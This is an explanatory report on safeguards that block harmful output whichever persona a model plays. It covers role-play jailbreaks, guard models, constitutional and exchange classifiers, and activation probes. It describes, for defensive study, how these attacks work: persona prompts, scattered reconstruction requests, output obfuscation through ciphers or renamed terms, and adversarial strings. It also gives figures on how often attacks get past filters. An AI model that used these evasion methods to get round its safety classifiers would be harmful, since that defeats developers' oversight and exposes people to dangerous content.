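# Persona-Agnostic Safeguards Against Elicited Harmful Behavior

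## Why guard against harmful output whichever persona produces it?

A persona-agnostic safeguard keeps a language model from producing harmful material, whichever character the model is playing. Developers train a chatbot's default assistant persona to refuse dangerous requests, but those refusals do not always carry over when a user asks the model to speak as a pirate, a defence lawyer or the villain of a story. Persona-agnostic safeguards therefore act on the text, or on the computation that produces it, regardless of the persona.

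### How a model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the answer comes out one token at a time, a safeguard can cut it off mid-sentence.

In each round, the text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations change with every prompt, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 4,096 activations per token in each. Each list is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and researchers often look for directions in that space. They average the activations over a few hundred harmful requests, do the same for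 harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction along which the two sets tend to separate, and a weighted sum of a new text's activations gives its position along that direction.

A persona is the character that a model presents in a conversation, whether its default assistant or one that a user has asked for. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) traces these characters to the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge number of books, articles and forum posts. To continue a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague for a reference while he quietly pursues the same job, the model needs some representation of what each of them wants. It learns to represent many characters this way. In post-training, developers take dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model's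 weights until the Assistant replies as they want. On this account, the Assistant is another of these characters, one that has received heavy additional training. Marks and colleagues offer this account as a useful mental model and are unsure how complete it is.

### Refusal as a habit of one character

In refusal training, a part of post-training, developers reward the model for declining harmful requests. The training dialogues have the Assistant speaking, so they directly teach the model to decline as the Assistant. Whether it also declines when playing another persona, such as a pirate, depends on how far this training generalizes.

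In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) edited activations to test whether a model's persona affects its refusals. They found a direction for a compliant persona in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and pushed the model along it while it responded to 313 forbidden requests. Refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Then removing the persona component at a late layer brought refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. The drop in refusals overstates the rise in compliance, since only 42% of the altered model's answers were real compliance and 56% were incoherent or otherwise broken. In a second small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refusals fell less, from 69.0% to 31.9%.

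Someone typing prompts cannot edit a model's activations, but ordinary role-play has a similar effect. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and compared the activations with and without role-play. Where role-play overturned a refusal, the activations for the harmful and harmless versions still differed strongly at the request, but the difference shrank where the answer begins. Reversing some of the internal changes restored refusal. It seems that the model still detects the harm but role-play weakens the link between detection and refusal. If so, a safeguard that reads the activations directly could still use that signal.

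An assigned persona has mixed effects on a model's caution. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models assigned a persona were at first more likely both to follow harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. Over a long conversation, their handling of harmful requests drifted back toward normal.

### Jailbreaks and detection errors

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and role-play is one of several kinds. Jailbreaks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question from an existing jailbreak collection. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Without the persona prompt, the same questions got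 harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

Such a rate always depends on which attacks the testers chose and who grades the answers. In Zhong and Li's experiment, one standard automatic grader put the altered Llama's compliance rate at 7%, which would seem fairly safe, but a fuller set of labels showed that the real rate was 42%.

Safeguards that detect harm make mistakes. A typical detector gives each exchange a score *s*, and the system blocks the exchange when *s* reaches a threshold *τ* that the developer has picked. A harmless exchange that gets blocked is a false positive, and a harmful one that gets through is a miss. Lowering *τ* reduces misses but increases false positives, so a claim that a detector "catches 95% of attacks" means little without knowing how much harmless traffic it blocks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore set the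 thresholds of two rival systems so that each refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations before comparing how well they withstood attacks.

Even a detector that wrongly blocks only 0.1% of harmless exchanges can block many of them. If a hypothetical service handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, a detector with that error rate that catches 95 of the harmful ones will block about 1,095 exchanges, roughly 1,000 of them harmless.

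### The argument

The case for safeguards that ignore persona runs as follows:

1. The damage that a set of instructions can do depends on the instructions and on the reader who follows them, and not on the character who recites them.
2. The person who writes the prompt can choose the character.
3. So an assessment of misuse has to count what people can get out of the model in any character, including those it would never adopt unprompted.
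4. Refusal training protects less well in some characters than in others.
5. So some of the safeguards around a dangerous capability should not depend on which character is active.

Premise 1 makes the question of authenticity irrelevant. People disagree about whether a jailbroken answer reveals what a model is "really" like or is just a performance, but a working recipe for a nerve agent is equally dangerous either way. The premise does not hold for everything a developer might want to block. A villain's threat in a play threatens nobody, and a bigoted monologue means something different coming from a character than from the assistant itself. The test set that Lu and colleagues used includes both kinds of material, with questions about ransomware and requests for a character's repugnant opinions. The argument is strongest for material that works equally well whichever persona produces it,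 such as synthesis routes, attack code, and operational plans.

Premise 3 already has some basis in regulation. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines model elicitation as systematically enhancing a model's capabilities and propensities so that evaluators can measure the full range "that can likely be attained". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, goes further for red-teaming, the authorized attempts to defeat a safeguard. It gives the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defenses, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than a tester.

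"Count whatever anyone can elicit" is too strong a rule, because an answer that takes an expert 100 hours to elicit is a smaller risk than one that takes a beginner a minute. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this effort. Its red team records how many harmful requests each member fulfils for a given amount of time spent evading safeguards. A separate model then estimates how many would-be attackers would spend that much time, and how much risk would exist without the AI assistant, so that only the risk the assistant adds is counted against it.

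That last step can change how we judge a particular jailbreak. In June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could identify the same ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but the comparison is the right one to make. So premise 3 holds in a modified form. Elicited harm counts whichever persona produces it, in proportion to how easy it is to obtain and how much it adds to what people could already do.

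### Does elicited behavior matter if nobody ordinarily elicits it?

One might object that these tests put the model under conditions most users never create. A model that gives harmful instructions only after an hour of coaxing could be safe for the millions of users who never coax it, so it would be wrong to call the model dangerous on that evidence.

This is right about the model's tendencies, and some evaluations measure only those. *PropensityBench* (2025), for example, treats the AI agent itself as the threat and examines the choices it makes under pressure. It explicitly excludes defenses against outside attack. A jailbreak test is the wrong way to find out whether an agent will cut corners unprompted.

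Average conversations reveal little about misuse, because attackers choose the conditions. Choosing conditions that work can also be very easy. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis of hackers' recovered prompt histories, found no sophisticated evasion. A bare claim of permission was enough most of the time, according to the team, quoted in IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* Hackers exposed these logs by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), so careful attackers are probably under-represented. Still, the finding weakens the objection, because the misuse required no elaborate character and occurred under conditions much like ordinary use.

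Models drift from their default persona even in ordinary use. In conversations simulated by Lu and colleagues, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI moved all three models away from their usual character, though nobody was attempting an attack.

### One recipe, three speakers

A harmless example shows what different safeguards can check. Suppose a bakery forbids its chatbot to reveal the recipe for its lemon cake. One customer asks for the recipe directly. Another asks for a story in which a retired baker teaches her grandson to make the cake. A third asks for a page from an old French cookbook, translated into English. All three answers contain the same quantities and oven temperature.

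| Safeguard | What it works on | Assistant gives the recipe | Baker in a story gives it | "Translated" page gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The whole conversation, through the model's own processing | Close to the refusals in training | The baker's role competes with the habit of refusing | The task resembles ordinary translation |
| Prompt filter | The customer's words | An open request | A request for fiction that mentions a cake | A request for a translation |
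| Answer filter | The words the model writes | The recipe | The recipe in dialogue | The recipe in old-fashioned prose |
| Activation-based safeguard | The model's activations as it reads and writes | Traces of request and recipe | The same, mixed with traces of the story | The same, mixed with traces of the translation task |

The answer filter's input varies least, because the customer needs the recipe and it must therefore appear somewhere in the answer. The filter fails if the customer gets the model to disguise the answer in a way that only the prompt explains. Cunningham and colleagues found such attacks against filters that read answers alone, so they turned to an exchange classifier, a separate model that judges the answer together with the prompt while the answer is being written. The activation-based safeguard can use the model's internal processing of both the prompt and the answer.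 Only measurement can show whether the recipe leaves a similar enough trace in all three cases, and a safeguard designed to ignore persona may still perform worse under some personas.

### Keeping the model in character instead

A developer could also go at the problem from the other end and stop the model from leaving its assistant character. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while their three models played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average role from the default assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Their intervention, activation capping, sets a floor on how far a model may move from the assistant's end of it. With *h* for the activations at a layer, *v* for the axis and *τ* for the floor, the rule is

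*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's present position along the axis. If *v* has length one, the floor is 5 and the position is 2, the bracket gives −3 and the rule adds three units of *v*, which brings the position up to 5. At a position of 7 nothing happens.

Capping is a small change, but it cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of general ability. Going by the success rates above, though, at least a quarter of the attacks would still work, and the models tested were open ones well short of the frontier. A more basic problem is that distance from the assistant is only a proxy for harm. The "angel" and "demon" personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. A cap strict enough to stop every harmful persona would presumably block many harmless ones too.

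Other safeguards change the persona itself, through training or prompting. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) fine-tunes a safe role into the model's weights. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a prompt assigning the role of "Safety Monitor" raised refusals on one set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. Researchers can also combine targeting the persona with strengthening refusal. In one set of role-play tests in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time when the researchers only suppressed the persona's direction, 38.0% when they only strengthened refusal, and 17.5% when they did both.

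A steadier character gives little protection against jailbreaks that work without changing the character. Some attacks are strings of near-gibberish that a computer search has found to work. Marks and colleagues think such a string is unlikely to make the model represent the Assistant as a more obliging person. They compare it to getting a story's author drunk, so that the writing goes wrong although the character is the same.

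### Where a safeguard can act

Developers can intervene on the prompt, the answer, the activations or the weights. A prompt filter can stop an exchange before the model writes anything, but it runs before there is an answer to check. A classifier on the answer can stop the answer midway. Constitutional classifiers, which are trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and restricted content, work on both prompts and answers. On the activations, a developer can run a linear probe, a weighted sum trained to predict whether an exchange is harmful, or can alter the activations, as capping does. Refusal training changes the weights, and so does training with circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's activations when it begins a harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) justified the method with a version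 of the argument above, that the internal representation behind a harmful output does not depend on the attack that elicited it.

Where a safeguard is placed also affects who can remove it. Filters and probes run alongside the model on the developer's servers, so anyone who downloads an open model can run it without them. A change to the weights is included in the download, though further training can remove it.

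## How do classifiers that read prompts and answers work?

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that scores a user's prompts, a chatbot's answers, or both for harm. It does not change the chatbot, whichever persona the chatbot is playing.

### Moderation filters and the first guard models

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to build such a filter. People collect thousands of examples and label them safe or unsafe under a written policy, then train a classifier on them. The classifier is not given the policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common, and it must be retrained whenever the policy changes. Filters of this type, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, are fast and cheap to run, and developers still use them.

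Guard models are language models retrained to moderate the text of other models. Meta released an early one, Llama Guard, in 2023. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta fine-tuned its general-purpose model Llama 2 7B to check both prompts and answers against a list of risk categories. Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard followed in 2024. WildGuard also detects whether the chatbot refused, which makes it useful for grading experiments. These first guards are now mostly of historical interest, though researchers still compare new ones against them.

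A typical guard model classifies a conversation by predicting text. A template presents the conversation and asks whether it is safe, and the guard completes the template with "safe" or "unsafe". The probability that the guard assigns to "unsafe" can serve as the score. Guards usually run twice, first to check the prompt before the chatbot replies, and later to check the finished answer with the prompt as context.

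### What current guard models score

Most published comparisons use a measure called F1. It combines precision *P*, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, with recall *R*, the share of harmful texts that the guard flags:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A guard that flags 80 of 100 harmful texts and 20 harmless ones has precision and recall of 0.8, so its F1 is also 0.8, usually written as 80. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared open guards on six benchmarks that mix harmful and harmless text. It also tested the guards on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

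| Guard model | Maker and year | Average F1 | Alarming but harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | Google, 2024 | 74.6 | 89.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta, 2024 | 78.1 | 94.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | Allen Institute, 2024 | 84.8 | 77.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Meta, 2025 | 75.8 | 93.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Alibaba, 2025 | 82.8 | 80.2% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | Lek and colleagues, 2026 | 84.9 | 87.9% |

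The newest guard beats the two-year-old WildGuard by less than a tenth of a point, in a test run by its own makers. Its advantage is that it reaches that score while passing many more of the harmless prompts. LLaDA-Guard works differently from the others. It hides some of the words in a text *x* and estimates how well it can fill them in, once on the assumption that the text is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe. The score is the difference:

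*s*(*x*) = log *p*(*x* | unsafe) − log *p*(*x* | safe)

A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the text better. The hidden words can come from anywhere in the text, so training makes the model account for all of it. An ordinary guard only has to predict one word, the verdict, and can do that by learning which phrases usually appear in unsafe text.

Classifiers do not seem to need to be large to perform well. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small guard whose F1 is competitive with that of models 23 to 90 times larger, at 16 times the throughput. Its developers list harmful requests framed as role-play among the areas that still need improvement.

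Scores like these depend heavily on what each benchmark counts as harmful. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million examples with three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. The guard treats controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. Its reported average F1 on English prompts is 90.0, but that figure uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. With either mode fixed for all benchmarks, the average is about 86, between the scores of two rivals, WildGuard (85.8) and PolyGuard (87.0). The higher figure is still relevant because a developer who knows which policy applies can pick the right mode. The gap between the two averages also shows that a good part of the "error" on these benchmarks is disagreement about the rules.

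F1 also depends on what share of the test exchanges are harmful. The previous section's hypothetical detector would have an F1 of 97 on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges, but only 16 on the service described there, where harmful exchanges are rare.

A more serious doubt is whether the scores carry over to unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them new and the rest from public collections. Qwen3Guard 8B judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts. The new prompts may also be harder, since many of them present a harmful request as business or research. The margin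 of error for 145 prompts is about eight points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop.

The Llama Guard models Young tested did especially badly, catching between 4.5% and 21.8% of the prompts they should have blocked. Different definitions of what to block may explain part of this. Qwen3Guard's policy treats a jailbreak attempt as a violation in itself. A guard that looks only for harmful subject matter could pass a jailbreak template that contains no harmful request, which could be reasonable if the answer is checked afterwards.

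### Writing a classifier constitution

General guards cover many kinds of harm at a moderate standard. At Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* for a much narrower purpose. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most harmful requests in a domain, mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reason that a beginner trying to make such a weapon needs many detailed answers and can't tell a correct one from a wrong one, so an attack that only works occasionally is of little use.

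Building these classifiers starts with a constitution, a written list of restricted and permitted content. In the published example, which covers chemical weapons, the restricted list includes acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponizing the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as evading export controls and order screening. The permitted list is far longer and includes the chemistry of soap, batteries, fermentation and fireworks, high-school laboratory procedures, and even very basic or vague information about chemical weapons.

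Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without examples generated from a long list of permitted content, keeping a general pool of harmless text in both cases. Including the examples improved robustness by over 40%. This is because a classifier trained without harmless chemistry gives some of it high scores, so the developer has to raise the blocking threshold to let it through, which also lets real attacks through.

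### From the constitution to training data

A chatbot trained to refuse is bad at writing harmful examples, so the researchers used a helpful-only model, which is trained to assist but not to refuse. It wrote prompts for the categories on both lists and then answered them. It still produced some refusals, which a second model removed. Sharma and colleagues found this cleaning crucial, because otherwise the classifier learns from refusals and off-topic replies mislabeled as harmful.

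The researchers next augment the data by making altered copies of each example. They translate the examples into other languages, rephrase them, vary the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the chatbot) and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. Each copy keeps the original's label because the content is the same. This step does the most to make the classifier's output independent of persona. If the same restricted procedure appears in plain English, in French and in role-play, always labelled "harmful", the classifier can do well in training only by responding to the procedure. More kinds of alteration, more data and a larger model each generally made the classifier more robust.

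The researchers also add ordinary harmless prompts and answers, which they collected from contractors instead of taking from users' conversations.

The team also trained an early prototype, with mixed results, on new attacks that a model wrote after reading descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. They left this material out of the training data for the later chemical-weapons classifiers. Some of the supposedly harmless examples the model produced were so close to the restricted categories that they blurred the line the classifier was meant to learn.

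### The input classifier

The input classifier is a fine-tuned copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and works much like a guard model. It receives a template containing the whole conversation and instructions on what to look for, which it completes with a verdict. The instructions include a warning that a harmful request may be hidden in innocent text or disguised as fictional role-play.

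The template also requires the input classifier to flag any attempt to teach the chatbot a cipher or a private language, regardless of the message's content. This rule is meant to stop users and the chatbot from agreeing on a code, because the system's other classifier sees only answers and can't judge one written in a code it doesn't know.

Sharma and colleagues got better results when they started from the base version of Haiku, before its training as an assistant. Assistant training already teaches a model what counts as harmful. For instance, a model that treats every discussion of explosives as dangerous has to unlearn that before it can apply a constitution concerned only with chemical weapons.

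### Scoring an answer before it is finished

Chatbots show their answers as they write them, so a filter that waits for the complete answer acts too late. The output classifier instead gives a new score at every token. A small added layer, called a value head, turns the classifier's internal activations into one number, *z*, rather than a written verdict.

Training is awkward because each example carries one label for the whole answer. With *y* = 1 for a harmful answer and *y* = 0 for a harmless one, and with *p*ₜ for the predicted probability of harm after *t* tokens out of *T*, the training process minimizes

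*L* = *λ* · *L*ₙₑₓₜ + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ), summed from *t* = 1 to *T*

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalizes wrong probabilities. For a harmful answer it equals −ln *p*ₜ, so the penalty is about 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a prediction of 0.1. The other term, *L*ₙₑₓₜ, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It is weighted by *λ* and discourages the classifier from fitting the labels too closely.

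There are two natural choices for *p*ₜ. One is the current score, σ(*z*ₜ), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The other is the highest score so far. The highest score matches how the system behaves in use, since nobody can take back a decision to stop. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the scores run 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3. The answer stops at the third token, and the lower fourth score never comes into play. But training on the maximum alone is unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the weights. Sharma and colleagues blend the two:

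*p*ₜ = (1 − *ω*) · σ(*z*ₜ) + *ω* · max σ(*z*ᵢ), with the maximum over all *i* ≤ *t*

The weight *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, so the classifier first learns from every token and gradually shifts to the rule it will use after training.

Stopping an answer midway helps only if the stop comes early enough. The researchers checked what a user would already have seen in the answers that the output classifier interrupted. Out of 10,000 attacks, 117 (1.17%) had yielded harmful detail before the interruption.

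Qwen approached the same problem by locating where each harmful training answer becomes unsafe. Several models continue the answer from every token. A token marks the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe and a separate judge also rates the text up to that point as unsafe. The judge is necessary because some models can produce a harmful continuation from a harmless opening. The resulting streaming version of Qwen3Guard scores about two points lower on average than the version that reads whole answers. On 813 answers in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence, the streaming version's first flag fell within that sentence nearly 86% of the time.

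### The automated test

To test the chemical-weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues took ten restricted questions and applied to them combinations of published jailbreaks, attacks from their own red-teaming, and transformations such as ciphers and translation. They kept a prompt only if it drew a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, so that garbled attacks would not inflate the results. A held-out subset of 5,681 prompts used techniques that were absent from the classifiers' training data.

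An attack counted as successful if a grading model found that the answer addressed the question and was not a refusal. The answer also had to cover at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer, including at least two distinct harmful ones.

According to Anthropic's announcement of the work, 86% of 10,000 synthetic prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its refusal training, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the system by 23.7%.

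The fall from 86% to 4.4% is so large that disagreements over grading hardly affect it. Predicting how often real attackers would succeed is harder. The test set leaned toward the most effective known attacks, so everyday attempts on the unguarded model would succeed less than 86% of the time. But the prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a person who gets blocked can try something else. Human testers did find ways past the classifiers, including one universal jailbreak in a public demonstration.

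The 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant. Wrongful blocks were more common in chemistry. Among 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model would have answered. They also wrongly blocked 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 1.50% of the easier chemistry questions in another test, MMLU. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so at least part of the problem seems to be that small models aren't capable enough at advanced chemistry to distinguish dangerous content from harmless content.

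### Two weaknesses of judging prompt and answer separately

The 2025 design uses separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer, so neither classifier reads both. Cunningham and colleagues tested the design further and found two kinds of attack that exploit this separation.

In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a request into parts that each look harmless, scatters them through a longer text, and has the chatbot put them together. The input classifier processes only the scattered parts. The request becomes visible when the chatbot starts to respond, after the input classifier has run.

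In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the chatbot to disguise its answer. Some disguises, such as a standard encoding, are recognizable from the answer alone. Others make sense only when read with the prompt, as when the bakery's chatbot gives the lemon-cake recipe with every ingredient renamed. The input classifier's ban on ciphers was meant to prevent this, but it works only when the classifier can recognize the prompt as an attempt to set up a code.

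Attackers can also combine the two techniques by scattering the request and disguising the answer. But the model's answers get worse, because unscrambling and disguising text leaves it less capacity for the problem itself. When Cunningham and colleagues ran two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. Harmful instructions are less dangerous when they contain errors, but the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find variants that reduce accuracy even less.

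### Judging the exchange as a whole

An exchange classifier reads both the prompt and the answer. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. As the chatbot answers, the classifier scores the prompt together with the answer so far, updating the score with each new batch of tokens. The software stores the computations for text the classifier has already read, so the classifier doesn't have to process that text again.

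Reading the prompt and answer together helps against both attacks. Substituted names are much easier to decode alongside the prompt that introduced them. When a request is scattered, the chatbot often reassembles the parts in a form that looks like a cipher, which input classifiers could already recognize. Cunningham and colleagues ran their existing input classifier on the whole exchange without training it specially for this role.

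The exchange classifier outperformed the older pair at matched thresholds. Human red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities in it less than half as often per attempt, and it refused 0.038% of real traffic, compared with 0.073% for the older pair.

The exchange classifier costs more because it uses a larger model to read the answers. The older pair used a Haiku-sized model for prompts and a smaller one for answers. The exchange classifier uses the Haiku-sized model for both, which makes the safeguard itself about 50% more expensive to run. For example, if the older pair added 24 cents to every dollar spent on running the chatbot, the exchange classifier would add about 36 cents. A later design passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier and costs far less than the older pair.

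The new system reads the prompt along with the answer, but it also uses a larger model than the old one. Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers are more robust, so some of the improvement may come from size, and the published figures don't separate the two effects. The stronger reason to include the prompt is that some answers may make sense only beside it, and no classifier, however large, can judge such answers reliably without it.

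Reading the prompt can also mislead a classifier. Open guard models have long read the prompt when judging a finished answer, and Lek and colleagues measured how far this distorts the verdict. The prompt changed the decision in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and 6% for LLaDA-Guard. The obvious risk is that a classifier flags a polite refusal because the question was alarming. In principle, a classifier that sees only the answer has an advantage here because it never reads anything the attacker wrote. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a developer could run one alongside an exchange classifier, though they tested the simpler arrangement.

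### Changing the rules

When a new kind of attack or danger appears, a developer using constitutional classifiers edits the constitution, generates new examples, fine-tunes the classifiers again, resets the thresholds and deploys the new version. The classifiers can be much smaller than the model they guard, and a language model writes most of the data, so nobody has to collect and label examples by hand. If a classifier keeps blocking an innocent topic, the developer can add the topic to the permitted list and retrain, which reduced such false positives in preliminary experiments by Sharma and colleagues.

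Retraining the guarded model takes more work, because any change to its weights can affect how it codes, writes or reasons, and the developer has to test all of that again. Retraining also may not fix the problem. When Sharma and colleagues trained models directly on successful attacks, what the models learned did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code.

A classifier can apply new rules without being retrained. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two open-weight sizes, reads the policy each time it makes a judgment and reasons about how the policy applies, so a developer can change the rules by editing a document. On an internal OpenAI test that counts an item as correct only if the model gets it right under several policies at once, the larger version scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases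 Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

Reasoning through a policy for every message is slow and takes a lot of compute. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches, and that it uses small, fast classifiers to select which content to reason about. It also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than a model that reasons from the policy. A dedicated classifier looks like the better choice for a narrow and dangerous subject such as chemical weapons, where the rules seldom change and mistakes can do serious harm. Reading the policy directly suits rules that change every few weeks.

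### What the constitution leaves out

A constitutional classifier blocks what its constitution restricts and is meant to allow everything else, including content about other crimes. The chemical-weapons constitution's list of permitted topics includes harmful ones unrelated to chemistry, such as ransomware, phishing and fake IDs. Sharma and colleagues included them so that the classifier would learn to recognize chemical-weapons content specifically rather than harmful content in general. Removing these topics made the classifiers perform worse.

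This classifier applies regardless of persona, but only to the subjects on its restricted list, so it doesn't flag a user who gets a chatbot to write ransomware in the voice of a film villain. Unless the developer runs another safeguard for cybercrime, the only protection is refusal training, which has the weaknesses under role-play described in the previous section.

Gaps inside a subject are harder to notice. If the people who write the constitution overlook a route to a weapon, the helpful-only model may generate no examples of it, and the classifier has to generalize from similar ones. The model also can't write realistic examples of a technique it hasn't learned. Testing may not reveal either gap if the testers draw their questions from the same list.

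## Can harm be detected from the model's internal activations?

A small classifier called a probe can learn which of a model's activations accompany harmful exchanges. On recorded attacks, a good probe detects harm about as well as a small language model that reads the text, using a tiny fraction of the compute. However, the probe flags more harmless scientific exchanges than the language model does. Developers therefore often use a probe to choose which exchanges get a check that takes more compute.

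### What a linear probe computes

A linear probe has one fixed weight for each activation. It multiplies every activation by its weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias. Imagine a tiny model with three activations per token, whose values at some token are 2, −1 and 0.5. With weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −2 and a bias of −0.5, the sum is

(1.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) + (−2 × 0.5) − 0.5 = 1

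This sum, the logit, can be any number. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), converts it into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 1 becomes 0.73 and a logit of −4 becomes 0.02.

To train the probe, a developer runs the model on thousands of exchanges labeled harmful or harmless, collects the activations, and adjusts the probe's weights until harmful exchanges score high and harmless ones score low. The model's own weights stay the same, so its answers don't change.

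Cunningham and colleagues designed their probe to score every token as the model writes:

*p*ₜ = σ(*W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*)

Here *ψ*ₜ is a list of the activations from all the model's layers at token *t*, *W* is the list of weights, *b* is the bias, and *p*ₜ is the predicted probability that the exchange is harmful, given the text so far. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *ψ*ₜ would have 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries. The formula uses the activations at only one token, but these already contain information about the earlier text, so the probe has some context.

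### Why one stray token should not block an answer

An answer can run to thousands of tokens, and a single score above the threshold stops it. A probe that judged each token separately would therefore block many harmless answers because of one odd word. Cunningham and colleagues average the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16, where *z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

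Suppose that in a 16-token window of an answer about soap-making, 15 tokens have logits of −3 and one, perhaps the name of a caustic chemical, has a logit of 8. Alone, that token would get a probability of harm above 0.999. The average over the window is (15 × −3 + 8) / 16 = −2.3, which gives a probability of 0.09, and the answer continues. If all 16 tokens had logits of 3, the average would be 3 and the probability would be 0.95.

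Averaging delays the alarm slightly. If the logits jump from −3 to 3 when the harmful part begins, the average takes eight tokens to reach zero. A longer window would delay the alarm further. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best in the team's tests, and both shorter and much longer ones let more attacks through.

In use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average. At each token, the new average is *α* times the latest logit plus (1 − *α*) times the old average, where *α* is a fixed fraction. This smooths the logits similarly, but the software stores only one number instead of the last 16 logits.

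### Why a harmless opening should not count against the probe

As with the output classifier, each training example has a single label, which is a problem when harm appears late. Suppose two answers begin with the same paragraph on the history of the dye industry. One continues with the history and is labeled "harmless", while the other turns to making a chemical weapon and is labeled "harmful". If every token counts equally in training, the probe's best prediction for the shared paragraph is 0.5, although the paragraph is harmless in both answers.

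Cunningham and colleagues fix this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

*L* = Σₜ *w*ₜ · BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), with *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ / *η*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ / *η*)

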